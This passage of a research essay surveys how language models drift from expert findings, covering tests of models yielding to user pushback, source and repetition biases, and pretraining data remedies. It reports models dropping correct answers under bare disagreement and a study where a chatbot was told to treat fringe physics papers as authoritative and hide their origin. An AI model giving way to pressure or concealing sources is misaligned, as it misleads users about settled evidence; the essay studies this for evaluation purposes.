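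Timing could matter as well. Cheon's sceptical users expressed doubt before the model answered, while UNESCO's testers objected after it answered. Developers train models to fix their mistakes when users complain, so a model may treat "that's wrong" as a request for a correction. UNESCO's testers also challenged only correct answers, so accuracy could not rise. No study seems to have varied these factors one at a time on the same claims.

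The length of the reply is easier to control. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when a model cannot finish its reasoning, the rates at which it gives in and corrects itself increase and decrease together. When it has room to reason, the two rates no longer move together, and self-correction becomes the larger effect. A test that demands one-word answers may therefore make a model look more sycophantic than it is in normal use.

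Newer models can be very steady under pushback on some tasks. In *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), a student insists that a correct solution to an engineering problem is wrong. GPT-6 Astra still confirmed the solution in 96.5% of cases and Claude Fable 5.1 in 92.5%. On problems they had already solved themselves, the proprietary models rejected the correct solution 12.4% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so most often (25.5%) and Gemini 4 Argon least often (1.6%). These results may not carry over to climate or vaccines, because a model can't check a scientific consensus by rederiving it, as it can by recalculating the forces in a bridge.

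### Claimed expertise and fringe papers

UNESCO's testers claimed expertise only after they had disagreed, so their results can't isolate the effect of that claim. Tang and Lin isolated it. They gave five models 1,989 yes-or-no questions from medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt meant to settle the answer. After the model answered, they told it either that "another assistant" disagreed or that another assistant who "specialized in the domain" did. In the main test, the other assistant gave no reason for disagreeing. Tang and Lin named no experts, so they measured the effect of calling an assistant a specialist, not of any scientist's reputation.

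GPT-4o-mini abandoned 16.9% of its correct answers when the specialist disagreed and 10.0% when the anonymous assistant did. Gemini 2.0 Flash, however, changed its answers less often and was more accurate when the objection carried the specialist label.

In the cleanest comparison, which gave both assistants the same two-sentence argument, the label raised the rate of changed answers by 4.4 to 5.6 percentage points in three models. The average increase was 2.0 points in four newer models, including GPT-5.6-terra and Claude Opus 4.8. Adding to the description that the specialist "may be wrong" cut Claude Sonnet 4's rate from 7.8% to 1.4%.

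Instructions can move a model away from a settled consensus far more than a label can. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) made two custom versions of ChatGPT 5.1, one about gravitational waves and one about the fine-structure constant, a basic quantity in atomic physics. They gave each version ten papers from viXra, an online repository for alternative theories, and told it to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to reveal where they came from.

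Two physicists then marked the answers out of ten. When the question was whether gravitational waves exist, they gave standard ChatGPT's answer 7 and 9, and the custom version's answer 1 and 0. The custom version's answer was that the waves are real but not ripples in spacetime.

This is good evidence that someone can build a fluent but misleading chatbot without retraining a model, and that its users might never know. The model was following instructions, though, so the result doesn't show that fringe papers alone can change a model's answers. To test that, one could supply the same papers without the instructions and check whether the answer mentions that most physicists reject them.

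### Telling stubbornness from fidelity

A model that never changed its answer would pass every resistance test described so far, so the tester also needs challenges that should change the model's answer.

Tang and Lin provide a simple way to weigh the two. Let *a* be the share of answers that are correct at first, *h* the share of correct answers that the model changes, and *b* the share of wrong answers that it changes. For yes-or-no questions,

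change in accuracy = (1 − a) × b − a × h

Accuracy therefore rises only if b/h is greater than a/(1 − a). When 90% of the first answers are correct, the model has to change wrong answers more than nine times as often as correct ones. In one test, GPT-4o-mini started with 91.8% correct. Faced with an argument from a specialist, it changed 70.0% of its wrong answers and 27.7% of its correct ones:

0.082 × 0.700 − 0.918 × 0.277 ≈ 0.057 − 0.254 ≈ −0.20

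It fixed most of its mistakes and still lost about 20 points.

The formula assumes that users challenge correct and wrong answers equally often. If they challenged wrong answers five times as often as correct ones, the ratio GPT-4o-mini needed would fall from about 11 to about 2.2. Its actual ratio was 2.5, so giving way would have helped slightly. On vaccines or climate change, many objections are probably to correct answers, which raises the ratio a model needs.

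Bare disagreement seems to contain little useful information for a model. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that empty challenges made correct answers wrong but did not repair wrong ones. A faithful model can reconsider when someone objects, but it needs a reason to change its answer:

| Challenge | Faithful response |
|---|---|
| "I don't believe that" | Keep the conclusion and give the main evidence for it |
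| "I'm a specialist, and you're wrong" | Keep the conclusion and ask what evidence the user has in mind |
| An argument that researchers have already answered | Keep the conclusion and explain their answer |
| A real correction, retraction or newer review | Change whatever it affects, and nothing else |
| A study the model cannot find | Say so, and explain what the study would change if it were real |

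The practice research has examples of both kinds of challenge. If a user insists that experts need no training, the model should not change its answer. If it has said that practice explains 26% of the variance in games, and the user points to the 2018 correction, it should change the figure to 24%, but it should not conclude that the whole meta-analysis is worthless.

The last row of the table is the hardest in practice. A model without web access often cannot tell an invented study from a real one published after its training ended. But a consensus usually rests on many studies, so a single contrary result would rarely overturn it even if it were real. The model can explain this without accusing the user of lying. If the model has web access, the tester can mention one real recent study and one invented one, and check whether the model looks them up.

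Some tests of whether a model changes its answer for better or worse use only invented evidence. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes a well-matched design in which software writes a rebuttal with a made-up citation. The rebuttal argues for a wrong answer if the model was right, and for the right answer if it was wrong. A model that changes its answer equally often either way is responding to the presentation, not the facts. But this design rewards the model for trusting a fake source even when it changes to the right answer, so the tester should add corrections based on real evidence.

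An instruction can make a model more selective about changing its answer, but it helps less when the model faces an argument. Tang and Lin told models to change an answer only if the excerpt supported the change. When the other assistant gave no reasons, this cut the number of correct answers that became wrong from 171 to 76 across three models. When the other assistant argued for the wrong answer, Claude Sonnet 4 switched to it in 20.2% of cases instead of 24.7%, and the four newer models showed no significant change. The instruction did not seem to make Claude resist correct arguments, since it accepted them slightly more often (61.5% against 57.7%), although only 26 questions tested this.

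A tester should report at least four numbers for each subject: the share of neutral questions answered correctly, the share of correct answers lost when the model simply reconsiders, the share lost to disagreement without evidence, and the share of wrong or outdated answers that the model fixes when shown real evidence. A model that loses 2% of its correct answers to disagreement but accepts only 5% of real corrections is stubborn, yet it would score nearly full marks on a test that measured only resistance.

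## Finding out why the popular version displaces the expert one

A failed test shows that a model repeats the popular version but not why, and the remedy depends on the cause. If the model never learned the paper's finding, giving it the paper should help. If it learned the finding but repeats popular pages from its search results instead, more searching could make the answer worse.

### One question, three runs

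The tester asks the same question three times and changes only the documents supplied. In the practice-hours case, it could be "What did Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Romer conclude in 1993 about how many hours of practice it takes to become an expert?" The first run supplies no documents, the second supplies the 1993 paper, and the third adds several popular restatements, such as a summary of *Outliers*, two blog posts and Lebrecht's notice of Ericsson's death. A faithful answer gives the average practice hours for the groups of violinists and explains that the study set no threshold. The popular answer is that mastery takes 10,000 hours.

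| Closed-book | With the paper | With the paper and restatements | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | Faithful | Faithful | The model doesn't know or doesn't recall the finding, but reads the paper well |
| Popular | Popular | Popular | What the model learned in training outweighs the paper, or the model misreads the paper |
| Either | Faithful | Popular | The restatements in the prompt displace the paper |
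| Faithful | Popular | Popular | The model broadens the paper's claims when summarizing it |
| Faithful | Faithful | Faithful | No fault on this question |

Each run needs many repeats, with the documents in a different order each time. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models contradictory answers from named sources, such as Encyclopaedia Britannica and Reddit, and no model consistently followed the reliable one. Llama 3.3 70B was 9 to 24 percentage points more accurate when Britannica came before Reddit, while GPT-4o was 7 to 22 points less accurate in that order. A tester who always put the expert paper first could reach opposite conclusions about these two models.

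Altering the documents can narrow down the explanation. If the tester changes the figure in every restatement to 12,000 hours, a model that answers "12,000" has copied the prompt, while one that answers "10,000" has probably drawn on its training. Changing the best group's total in the paper from 7,410 to 6,410 hours shows whether the model uses the paper at all. The tester should also replace the restatements with irrelevant pages of the same length, because a long prompt can cause errors by itself.

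The first row of the table covers two problems. A model may never have learned the finding, or it may have learned it and still give the popular answer. A narrower question, such as how many hours the best violinists had practised by age 18, helps separate them. Developers can also put the question to the *base model*, which has only been through pretraining. If the base model usually gives the faithful answer and the finished model doesn't, post-training is the likely cause.

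The third run is worth doing even when the model's closed-book answer is reliable. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (*Illusions of Confidence?*, 2026) collected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, accuracy fell to 33.8%. Facts held up better when the model also knew related facts. With Qwen2.5, misleading statements from simulated colleagues cut accuracy by 16 points where the model knew the related facts best and by 26 points where it knew them worst. In the practice case, the related questions could cover who took part, how the researchers measured practice, and what Ericsson thought of Gladwell's rule.

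### Tests on psychology myths

In *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, Koopman and Zuccon (2025) used a procedure close to this one. They took 50 statements that a book on popular psychology classes as myths. Some concern education, such as the claims that people are either left-brained or right-brained and that classical music makes infants more intelligent. Four models labeled each statement true or false, first with no accompanying text and later with a passage that argued for the myth. A language model had written these passages under instructions to leave out contrary evidence.

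| Model | Myths accepted, closed-book | Myths accepted, with a passage supporting the myth |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 8% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 51% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 41% |

The human results used for comparison were 63% and 51%. So the models had mostly learned to reject these myths, even though the web often repeats them. Three of the four models then accepted far more of the myths after reading a single persuasive passage. An ordinary web passage did much less harm. After reading one, Llama 4 went from accepting 8% of the myths to 0%, and Gemini went from 8% to 10%.

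The closed-book figures probably make the models look better than they are. Every statement on the list counts as false, so a model that answered "false" to everything would get a perfect score. The list also includes claims that specialists might well debate, such as "Psychiatric labels stigmatize and cause harm to people". And because the myths are famous, many pages debunk them, while hardly any correct someone who quotes the 14% figure for practice without mentioning how much it varies by field.

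Koopman and Zuccon also asked models to explain why each statement was a myth, then supplied the explanation as a document. Acceptance of the myths fell to zero for every model except GPT-4o, at 8%. They conclude that the models already knew enough to refute the myths. That is plausible, but the request told the models that the statements were false. A tester should also ask models to explain why some true statements are myths, to see whether they "debunk" those too.

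### Common wording

The oldest explanation is that pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people write, including their mistakes. *TruthfulQA* (2021) called the resulting errors *imitative falsehoods* and collected questions that many people answer wrongly. The large models of 2021 were much less truthful than people, and making models larger seemed unlikely to solve the problem by itself, because larger models predict text better.

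Scores have improved a great deal since then. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that current models come close to the human score on the newer two-option version of the test. The best score on one public TruthfulQA leaderboard in May 2026 was only 66.9%, but it belonged to a small model, Granite 3.3 8B, so the leaderboard evidently leaves out the strongest models.

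But high scores on this test are weak evidence of fidelity. Namjoo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, including length and the number of negations and hedges. It picked out true answers with 68.9% accuracy without seeing the questions. Without the count of negations, accuracy fell to 62.5%. The true answer to a question about a misconception often contains "no" or "not", so a model can gain points by learning to contradict popular-sounding claims. That habit can replace one distortion with another, as when a model corrects the 10,000-hour rule by giving the 14% figure without context. Namjoo and colleagues have released a 476-question subset of the 790 in which the six features barely separate true answers from false ones.

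A model can also favour the popular version when that version isn't in the majority. Suppose half the passages about practice contain one sentence, "mastery takes 10,000 hours", and the other half state the accurate finding in five equally common ways. A model that matched these frequencies would give the popular sentence a probability of 50% and each accurate one 10%. At a low temperature, where the model nearly always produces the most likely text, it could repeat the popular sentence almost every time. Real models choose one word fragment at a time, so the result depends on where the sentences diverge. To check for this effect, a tester can raise the temperature, collect many answers and count them by meaning.

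### Facts that a model rarely saw

A model may also repeat the popular version because it barely learned the expert one. Kandpal and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) that models answered factual questions more accurately when more of their training documents were relevant to the question. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that the same relationship holds across several languages, appears early in pretraining and becomes stronger as training continues.

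The order of the names in a question also matters. In *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025), models more readily recognized a fact when the common name came before the rare one. "Malcolm Gladwell popularized the work of Ralf Krampe and his co-authors" might therefore be easier for a model to recognize than "The work of Ralf Krampe and his co-authors was popularized by Malcolm Gladwell". A tester should try both orders before concluding that a model lacks the fact.

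A model may not have learned the details of the 1993 study, even though thousands of papers cite it. Most citations are a few words long, and few would give the average hours for each group. The model's training data could therefore contain the paper's title thousands of times but its results only rarely.

Frequency may also explain why some models give the popular answer even when the paper is in the prompt. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) treats the model as combining the evidence in the prompt with a prior, a starting expectation based on how often things occur together in the training data. If one association is much more common, the model can choose it even when the prompt favours another. Suppose the training data makes "there is a 10,000-hour threshold" nine times as likely as "there is no threshold" for a question about expertise. By Bayes' rule, the prompt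 would have to favour "there is no threshold" by more than nine to one to reverse the answer. A paper that reports group averages without explicitly denying a threshold may not provide strong enough evidence. If this is the cause, adding a sentence such as "These averages are not a minimum requirement" to the paper should change the answer.

### What raters reward

Post-training can strengthen the popular version if the people who rate answers prefer familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this preference *typicality bias*. They took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of ratings. Within each pair, both answers responded to the same request and had the same rating for correctness. The answer that a base model found more predictable tended to get a higher rating for helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues describe an answer's rating as

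rating = true usefulness + α × log(probability under the base model)

and estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. If α were zero, familiarity would make no difference.

Post-training usually includes a penalty, β, for moving too far from the base model. If raters consider several answers equally useful, the best policy under this formula raises each answer's original probability to the power γ = 1 + α/β, then rescales the results to total 100%. Suppose the base model gives the popular answer 60% of the time and the faithful one 40%, and raters can't tell which is right. With γ = 2, the popular answer's share rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 69%. With γ = 5, it rises to 88%, even though no rater meant to reward an error.

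The 0.57 can't be used directly in this calculation, because Zhang and colleagues measured probability per word fragment, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. Their data probably also misses part of the problem, because they compared only answers with equal correctness ratings. This excluded cases in which a rater marked the popular answer as more correct because it was familiar. Confident wording could have a similar effect. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) starts from the hypothesis that people are more likely to believe a statement that sounds assertive.

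The evidence on confidence is more specific than "raters like certainty". Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined a *reward model*, software that learns from human ratings and then scores answers during training. They gave it questions about capital cities, each with only the opening words of a reply:

| Opening | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | "It's" | 4.03 |
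| Emphatic | "I'm 100% certain it's" | 0.82 |
| Hedged | "I think it's" | −1.86 |

The ratings used to train the reward model also showed a bias against hedging and no bias towards emphasis. Hedges appeared in 5.0% of the answers that raters rejected and 4.5% of those they chose. Base models hedged more often than they emphasized, and models trained on human ratings did the reverse. All these models date from 2023 or earlier.

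It is reasonable for a reward model to penalize "I think it's" when the question has a known answer, such as the capital of a country. The penalty does harm if it also applies to phrases like "in this study of 30 violinists" or "researchers disagree". Zhou and colleagues didn't test such phrases, so to find out, a developer would have to give the reward model pairs of expert summaries that differ only in the limits they state.

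Language models used as judges may also have these biases. *OffsetBias* (2024) describes a "familiar knowledge bias", in which judge models choose commonly known content over an answer that does exactly what the user asked. But post-training may not make this bias much worse. According to *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), post-training makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely increases the model's preference for predictable writing as a judge.

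Further training does not always narrow a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) examines training on example answers rather than ratings. Depending on the model and the data, answers varied too little or too much, and training could bring the variation closer to the target in both cases. A developer therefore needs to compare the base and finished models on the relevant questions before blaming the raters.

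### Thirteen models and invented sources

The remaining explanation concerns the third run, where popular documents compete with the paper. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) measures how much a model's answer depends on who makes a claim and how often the claim appears. The experiments covered 13 models of 3 to 72 billion parameters from four families (Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3).

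Everything in the test was fictional, so the models could not draw on facts from training. Each prompt contained two tables about the same invented person, place, organization or other item, and the tables disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth. There were 7,440 such pairs. The model had to choose between the two values, A and B. Schuster and colleagues recorded the probability it gave to each, first without sources and then with an invented source for each table. The sources were government agencies, newspapers, social media users and named individuals. Then they calculated

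source preference = probability of A with sources − probability of A without sources

If a model gives A 50% without sources and 58% once A comes from a government agency and B from a social media user, its preference for the agency is 8 percentage points. Subtracting the first figure removes the effect of any tendency to choose A for other reasons. Every pair also appeared in both orders.

All 13 models favoured a claim with a source over one without. Overall, they favoured government sources most, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users, and 11 models ranked both government and newspapers above both individuals and social media users. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. A source's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

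Asking a model which source it trusts is a poor substitute for this test. Schuster and colleagues compared the two methods in 195 cases. The stated preference was in the same direction as the measured one but stronger in 139 cases, and in the opposite direction in 38.

We can't tell from the order where a research paper would rank, because the test included no scientific journals. Government agencies and newspapers also publish many popular restatements. A model that ranked sources this way could prefer a newspaper's account of the violin study to a careful correction by an individual psychologist.

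### Repetition in the prompt

Schuster and colleagues then repeated the claim from the least favoured kind of source. In each version below, a government agency contradicts the social media claim in a separate table. The last column shows how much the average preference changed from the same test without the addition.

| How the social media claim appears | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, from two different users | 33.9 points |
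| Two identical tables, from the same user | 30.0 points |
| One table that names two users | 6.2 points |

In the first two versions, every model switched to favouring the social media claim. In the third, which named a second supporter without repeating the table, the models kept their preference for the government. The first result is not clearly a mistake, because two users who agree might provide some weak support for a claim. But a second copy from the same user adds no evidence, and it had almost as large an effect. The models seem to have responded mainly to the repeated text and only a little to the number of sources.

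The effect of repetition can be much larger than the source preference it reverses. Gemma-3-4B favoured the government over social media by 3.4 points, but repetition shifted its answers by 33 points. In most models, repeating a claim that had no source also outweighed a single copy with a source.

Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess each source's credibility and added that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". These instructions reduced the effect but usually didn't restore the original order. Further training worked better, at least on the one small model they tried.

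These results fit the third row of the diagnostic table. If a search returns the violin paper and five pages that repeat the 10,000-hour rule, the model could favor the rule just because more pages state it. The test's design limits how far this applies. It gave the models plain tables of equally plausible facts and required a single-letter answer without reasoning first. Web pages paraphrase each other more often than they copy whole tables, and a model with room to reason might detect that two documents are identical. The tester can check for this effect by comparing three versions of the third run: the paper with one blog post, with five copies of that post, and with five differently worded posts.

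### Repetition in the training data

The experiment on invented sources does not show that repetition in the training data is why models give the 10,000-hour rule instead of the expert finding in closed-book answers. Repeated text in a prompt affects one answer without changing the model, whereas repeated text in training gradually changes the model's internal numbers, alongside billions of other passages. Developers also commonly remove exact duplicates from their training data, so most of the remaining repetition is paraphrase.

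Two studies examine training directly. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, wrote conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people in different styles and trained an existing model, LLaMA2-7B, on them. Then they checked which version of each fact the model assigned a higher probability.

| Styles compared | Share of facts on which the first style won |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
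| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Scientific report and social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |

Formal writing had an advantage, but scientific reports had no advantage over newspapers. This is a problem for expert findings because newspaper stories that exaggerate a study are also written formally.

Li and colleagues also showed that such preferences can come from agreement with the rest of the data. They invented two groups of newspapers and made one group agree with most of the other biographies. When the two groups later disagreed about new people, the model favoured the group that had usually been in the majority. With a nine-to-one majority on the side of the novels, it even came to favour novels over newspapers. If real pretraining works like this, a specialist paper that contradicts many popular pages could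 lose influence on other questions too. But Li and colleagues started from an already pretrained model, and they acknowledge that they did not test pretraining itself.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, did train models from scratch, on maths problems that appeared with both correct and incorrect solutions. Some models saw random errors, and others saw errors that all followed one false rule. Krestnikov measured how much probability the correct solution received, as a share of the total for it and every error the test could generate. A model that simply matched the frequencies in its training data would get the score in the last column. These are the results for models with 86 million parameters:

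| Errors in the training data | Correct solution's share | Expected from frequency alone |
|---|---|---|
| One random error per correct solution | 56.3% | 50% |
| Two random errors | 44.9% | 33.3% |
| Four random errors | 36.1% | 20% |
| One error that follows a consistent false rule | 48.8% | 50% |

The models somewhat favored correct solutions over scattered errors, but not over errors that followed a consistent false rule. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model assigned the false answer a higher probability in 72% of the pairs. When 80% did, it did so in 90% of the pairs.

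The 10,000-hour rule resembles the consistent error, since thousands of pages repeat the same mistake. Random slips, such as a blog post that gives the wrong number of violinists, should matter less. Krestnikov's experiments are the best evidence that repetition in training can displace a correct answer, but they differ greatly from the case of the 10,000-hour rule. The models had at most about 3 billion parameters, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial ones. In a separate experiment, models slightly favoured the correct answer over one consistent false rule, and Krestnikov can't explain why. A model can also, in principle, work out the right answer to a maths problem, but it can't tell from the wording of the 10,000-hour rule that the rule misreports a study.

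A direct test would be to train two models on the same large collection of text, with some of the popular restatements of chosen findings removed for one of them, and then put both through the three runs. Koopman and Zuccon suggest using OLMo 2, a fully open model, for a similar experiment on myths. Until someone runs the direct test, a developer who finds the popular version in closed-book answers can reasonably suspect that repetition in the training data is the cause, but should not use the 30-point shifts from the prompt experiments to estimate its effect.

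## Training a model to tie claims to their sources

When a model gives the popular version of a finding in closed-book answers, its developer can change the pretraining data or label each document so that the model can learn where a claim came from. Nobody seems to have tested these methods on contested expert conclusions. Most of the experiments use invented biographies or general-knowledge questions, so they show whether a model can connect a fact with a source, but not whether it would describe the dispute over practice correctly.

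### Raising the share of research papers

Developers already give some kinds of text extra weight in pretraining. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, describes pretraining on about 805 billion *tokens* (words or word fragments). The first 69% was a broad mixture of web pages, books, scientific articles and code. The next 26% gave more weight to mathematics, science, software engineering and analytical text, and the last 5% was curated material such as formal proofs and reference documentation. A developer could favour journal articles and systematic reviews in the same way. This would add little cost because the total amount of training would stay the same.

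But extra weight may not be enough. Suppose the collection contains one article that corrects the 10,000-hour rule and 99 pages that repeat it. Including the article five times raises its share from 1% to just under 5%, and it would take 99 copies to match the other pages. Repeating the same text also has limited value, because a model can memorize facts that always appear in the same wording and still be almost unable to answer questions about them, according to *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024).

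Many developers also use software that scores documents for quality. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, argue that familiar signs of quality may not match how useful a document turns out to be. They want developers to trace which documents helped a model, work out what those documents have in common, and test that property on new data. A filter that rewards formal prose would probably also keep many newspaper stories that exaggerate expert findings. A better filter might check whether a document reports its own sample and methods, or at least names the study it describes.

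Research papers are not uniformly careful either. *SciZoom* (2026) found that the use of hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" in machine-learning abstracts fell 22.8% after language models came into wide use, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. Researchers' use of language models to write could explain the drop, which may not hold in other fields. Even so, the finding is a reason to train on full papers, which include the limitations, and not just abstracts.

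### Removing duplicates

Deduplication takes a lot of computation, but most developers do it because it makes training more efficient. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an open language model, describes removing exact duplicates, which made up about 17% of a collection, leaving 40.2 billion documents. The developers could then choose what to repeat instead of accepting the balance they found on the web.

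Near-duplicates are harder to find. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a common method, MinHash, which compares the five-word sequences in two documents. Their similarity, *s*, is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of different sequences in both together. The software calculates 14 groups of eight numbers for each document, and each number has a probability *s* of matching its counterpart in the other document. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one group:

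probability of a match = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

The probability is about 99% at a similarity of 0.85, about 5% at 0.5, and less than 1 in 10,000 at 0.2. The method therefore removes copies of a press release but keeps nearly all the blog posts that retell it in other words. Another gap, which *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out, is that repeated text often makes up only part of a document. Some developers also remove repeated passages, but that doesn't catch paraphrases either. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) notes that pages with the same content survive even aggressive deduplication.

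These leftovers still influence the model. *Merlin* (2026) cites an earlier finding that near-copies contribute about 0.8 times as much to memorization as exact copies. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) reports that as models become more capable, documents with the same meaning affect training in the same way even when worded differently. Deduplication by wording may therefore reduce the popular version's influence less in large models than in small ones.

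A developer could group pages by meaning and keep one from each group, but this might delete independent studies that reached the same result. A safer method would be to group pages by the study they rely on, then keep the study and a few accurate retellings. The developer should also check whether later steps partly undo the deduplication. FineWeb2's pipeline, for example, repeats some documents after deduplication, based partly on how many duplicates they had. If widely copied pages are repeated more, they regain some of the extra weight that deduplication removed.

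### Machine-rephrased training text

Good human-written text is running short, so developers increasingly have language models rewrite web pages for use in pretraining. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes a dataset with 486 billion tokens of rephrased text, and tests prompts that turn a page into a list of frequently asked questions, a table or a tutorial. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) uses prompts that turn pages into clear, well-structured English in the style of Wikipedia, or into a conversation of questions and answers. Rewriting a page in a new format could easily remove its caveats. For example, a tutorial on learning the violin might keep a target of 10,000 hours but omit the warning that the students behind that figure estimated their practice from memory.

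*From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) provides some direct evidence that rewriting removes qualifiers. Language models repeatedly paraphrased medical text, including chest X-ray reports. "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens. The medical texts also had more qualifiers to remove, with 4.84 markers of uncertainty per 100 words, compared with 1.54 in the study's other texts, which came from science communication.

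The best measurements of faithfulness come from Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*. They had a small model, OLMo2-1B-Instruct, turn web documents into other formats, such as questions with answers. Then they trained it with rewards for good writing, for faithfulness to the document, and for text that the model in pretraining had not yet absorbed. A separate model judged the results on 1,000 new documents:

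| Rewriting model | Faithful outputs |
|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% |
| Trained without the faithfulness reward | 55.0% |
| Trained with all the rewards | 96.1% |

Before training, 57% of the outputs contained an incorrect or unsupported answer. An unchecked small model is therefore a poor choice for rewriting research, although larger ones may do better. Rewriting closed 39% of the performance gap between training on repeated text and training on new text, and the faithfulness reward raised this to 79%.

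The 96.1% warrants some caution because the judge that measured it also supplied the reward. Yu and Xiong also checked whether names from the source appeared in the output, and this improved too. But neither check specifically tests for lost qualifiers. For plain rephrasing, the faithfulness reward requires similar meaning, the same structure, and a length of at most 1.25 times the original. *RePro* (2025) introduced these checks and has no separate one for hedges or scope. Changing "was associated with" to "causes" would barely affect the length or structure, and might not lower the similarity enough to fail.

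Rewriting can also increase the popular version's share of the training data. Suppose a collection has 90 popular pages and 10 expert ones, and a model rewrites each page four times. Faithful rewrites would keep the expert share at 10%, but if half the rewrites of expert pages leave out the limits on the finding and repeat the popular version, only 30 of the 500 pages, including the originals, are expert, or 6%. Deduplication would keep most of the rewrites because their wording differs.

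The same technique can strengthen the expert version if the developer applies it selectively. Allen-Zhu and Li found that describing a fact in many ways helps a model use it and does not reduce how much the model can store. A developer could therefore rewrite the violin study 40 times, keeping its sample, measurements and group averages in each version. The developer could adapt a prompt from *KItCAT* (2026) that forbids removing facts and requires keeping any source the text mentions. The adapted prompt should also require keeping each qualifier, and someone should check a sample of the rewrites with the feature-by-feature comparison used for summaries.

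### Putting source labels in pretraining

Web pages normally enter pretraining as plain text, so the model may never see where they came from. Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether a label helps a model learn from good sources when most of the collection is bad. They trained small models on invented biographies. One-eighth of the text was useful and repeated each fact many times. The rest was junk biographies of 100 million other people, who each appeared rarely. In one version, every useful document began with a special token. The table shows how much less useful knowledge these models could store than models that saw each useful fact 100 times with no junk.

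| Times each useful fact appeared | Without a label | With a label |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 20 times less | 2 times less |
| 300 | 3 times less | About the same |
| 600 | 1.5 times less | – |
| 1,000 | 1.3 times less | – |

Nothing in the training data stated that the token marked useful text. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to the domain name "wikipedia.org" and recommend adding domain names to all pretraining documents, which would take very little effort.

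In a related experiment, junk that consisted of a few facts repeated very often did not slow the learning of useful facts at all. But the repeated facts were about different people, so they never contradicted the useful ones. Millions of pages about the popular 10,000-hour rule may still mislead a model about violinists, even if they don't stop it from learning about unrelated topics such as flight stockings.

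Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tried labels on real web pages. For the first 90% of pretraining, they put each page's domain name before its text. The model did not have to predict the label, only the text that followed. For the last 10% they left the labels out, so that the model would also work without them. These are the results for models with 1.6 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts):

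| Pretraining | Average of ten tests | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 160 billion tokens | 55.7 | 35.2 |
| Standard, with pages selected for quality | 56.0 | 37.8 |
| Standard, 240 billion tokens | 56.7 | 37.8 |
| Domain names, 160 billion tokens | 56.7 | 38.5 |

With labels, the model matched the average score of one trained on 50% more text. Of these tests, TruthfulQA comes closest to measuring fidelity, but the 3.3-point gain amounts to fewer than 30 of its roughly 800 questions. Selecting pages for quality or adding more text gave most of the same gain, and Gao and colleagues trained each model only once.

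Replacing every domain name with a random string, the same one for every page of a site, gave the same average of 56.7 as the real names. Showing the model which pages belonged together was therefore enough, even without meaningful names. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to favour useful groups, or may simply organize the material better without judging its quality, but their experiments don't show which.

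The labels also let users steer the model. On a test of common-sense questions, the model scored 54.7% with no label, 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% when it began with the address of 4chan, an anonymous message board. A developer could try the same with a medical journal's address, which might make the answers more accurate or only make them sound like a medical journal.

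Later studies show where labels fail. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that detailed labels cut the text needed to reach a given score by up to 40%, while broad categories made no noticeable difference. Combining domain names with quality scores removed the benefit. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), which used artificial languages, found that labels can make a model worse at inferring the kind of text from a short passage. This is a concern for chatbots because people often ask one-line questions without naming a source.

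*MAPLE* (2026) comes closest to addressing the problem of competing answers. It tested models trained on news with questions whose right answer depends on the country. Keeping the source information in pretraining gave a modest but consistent benefit beyond supplying it with the question. *MAPLE* suggests that labels for publication dates and types of source could help in the same way. Research papers would be a good test, because "26% in games" accurately reports the 2014 meta-analysis before its correction and "24% in games" accurately reports it afterward.

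### Citing from memory

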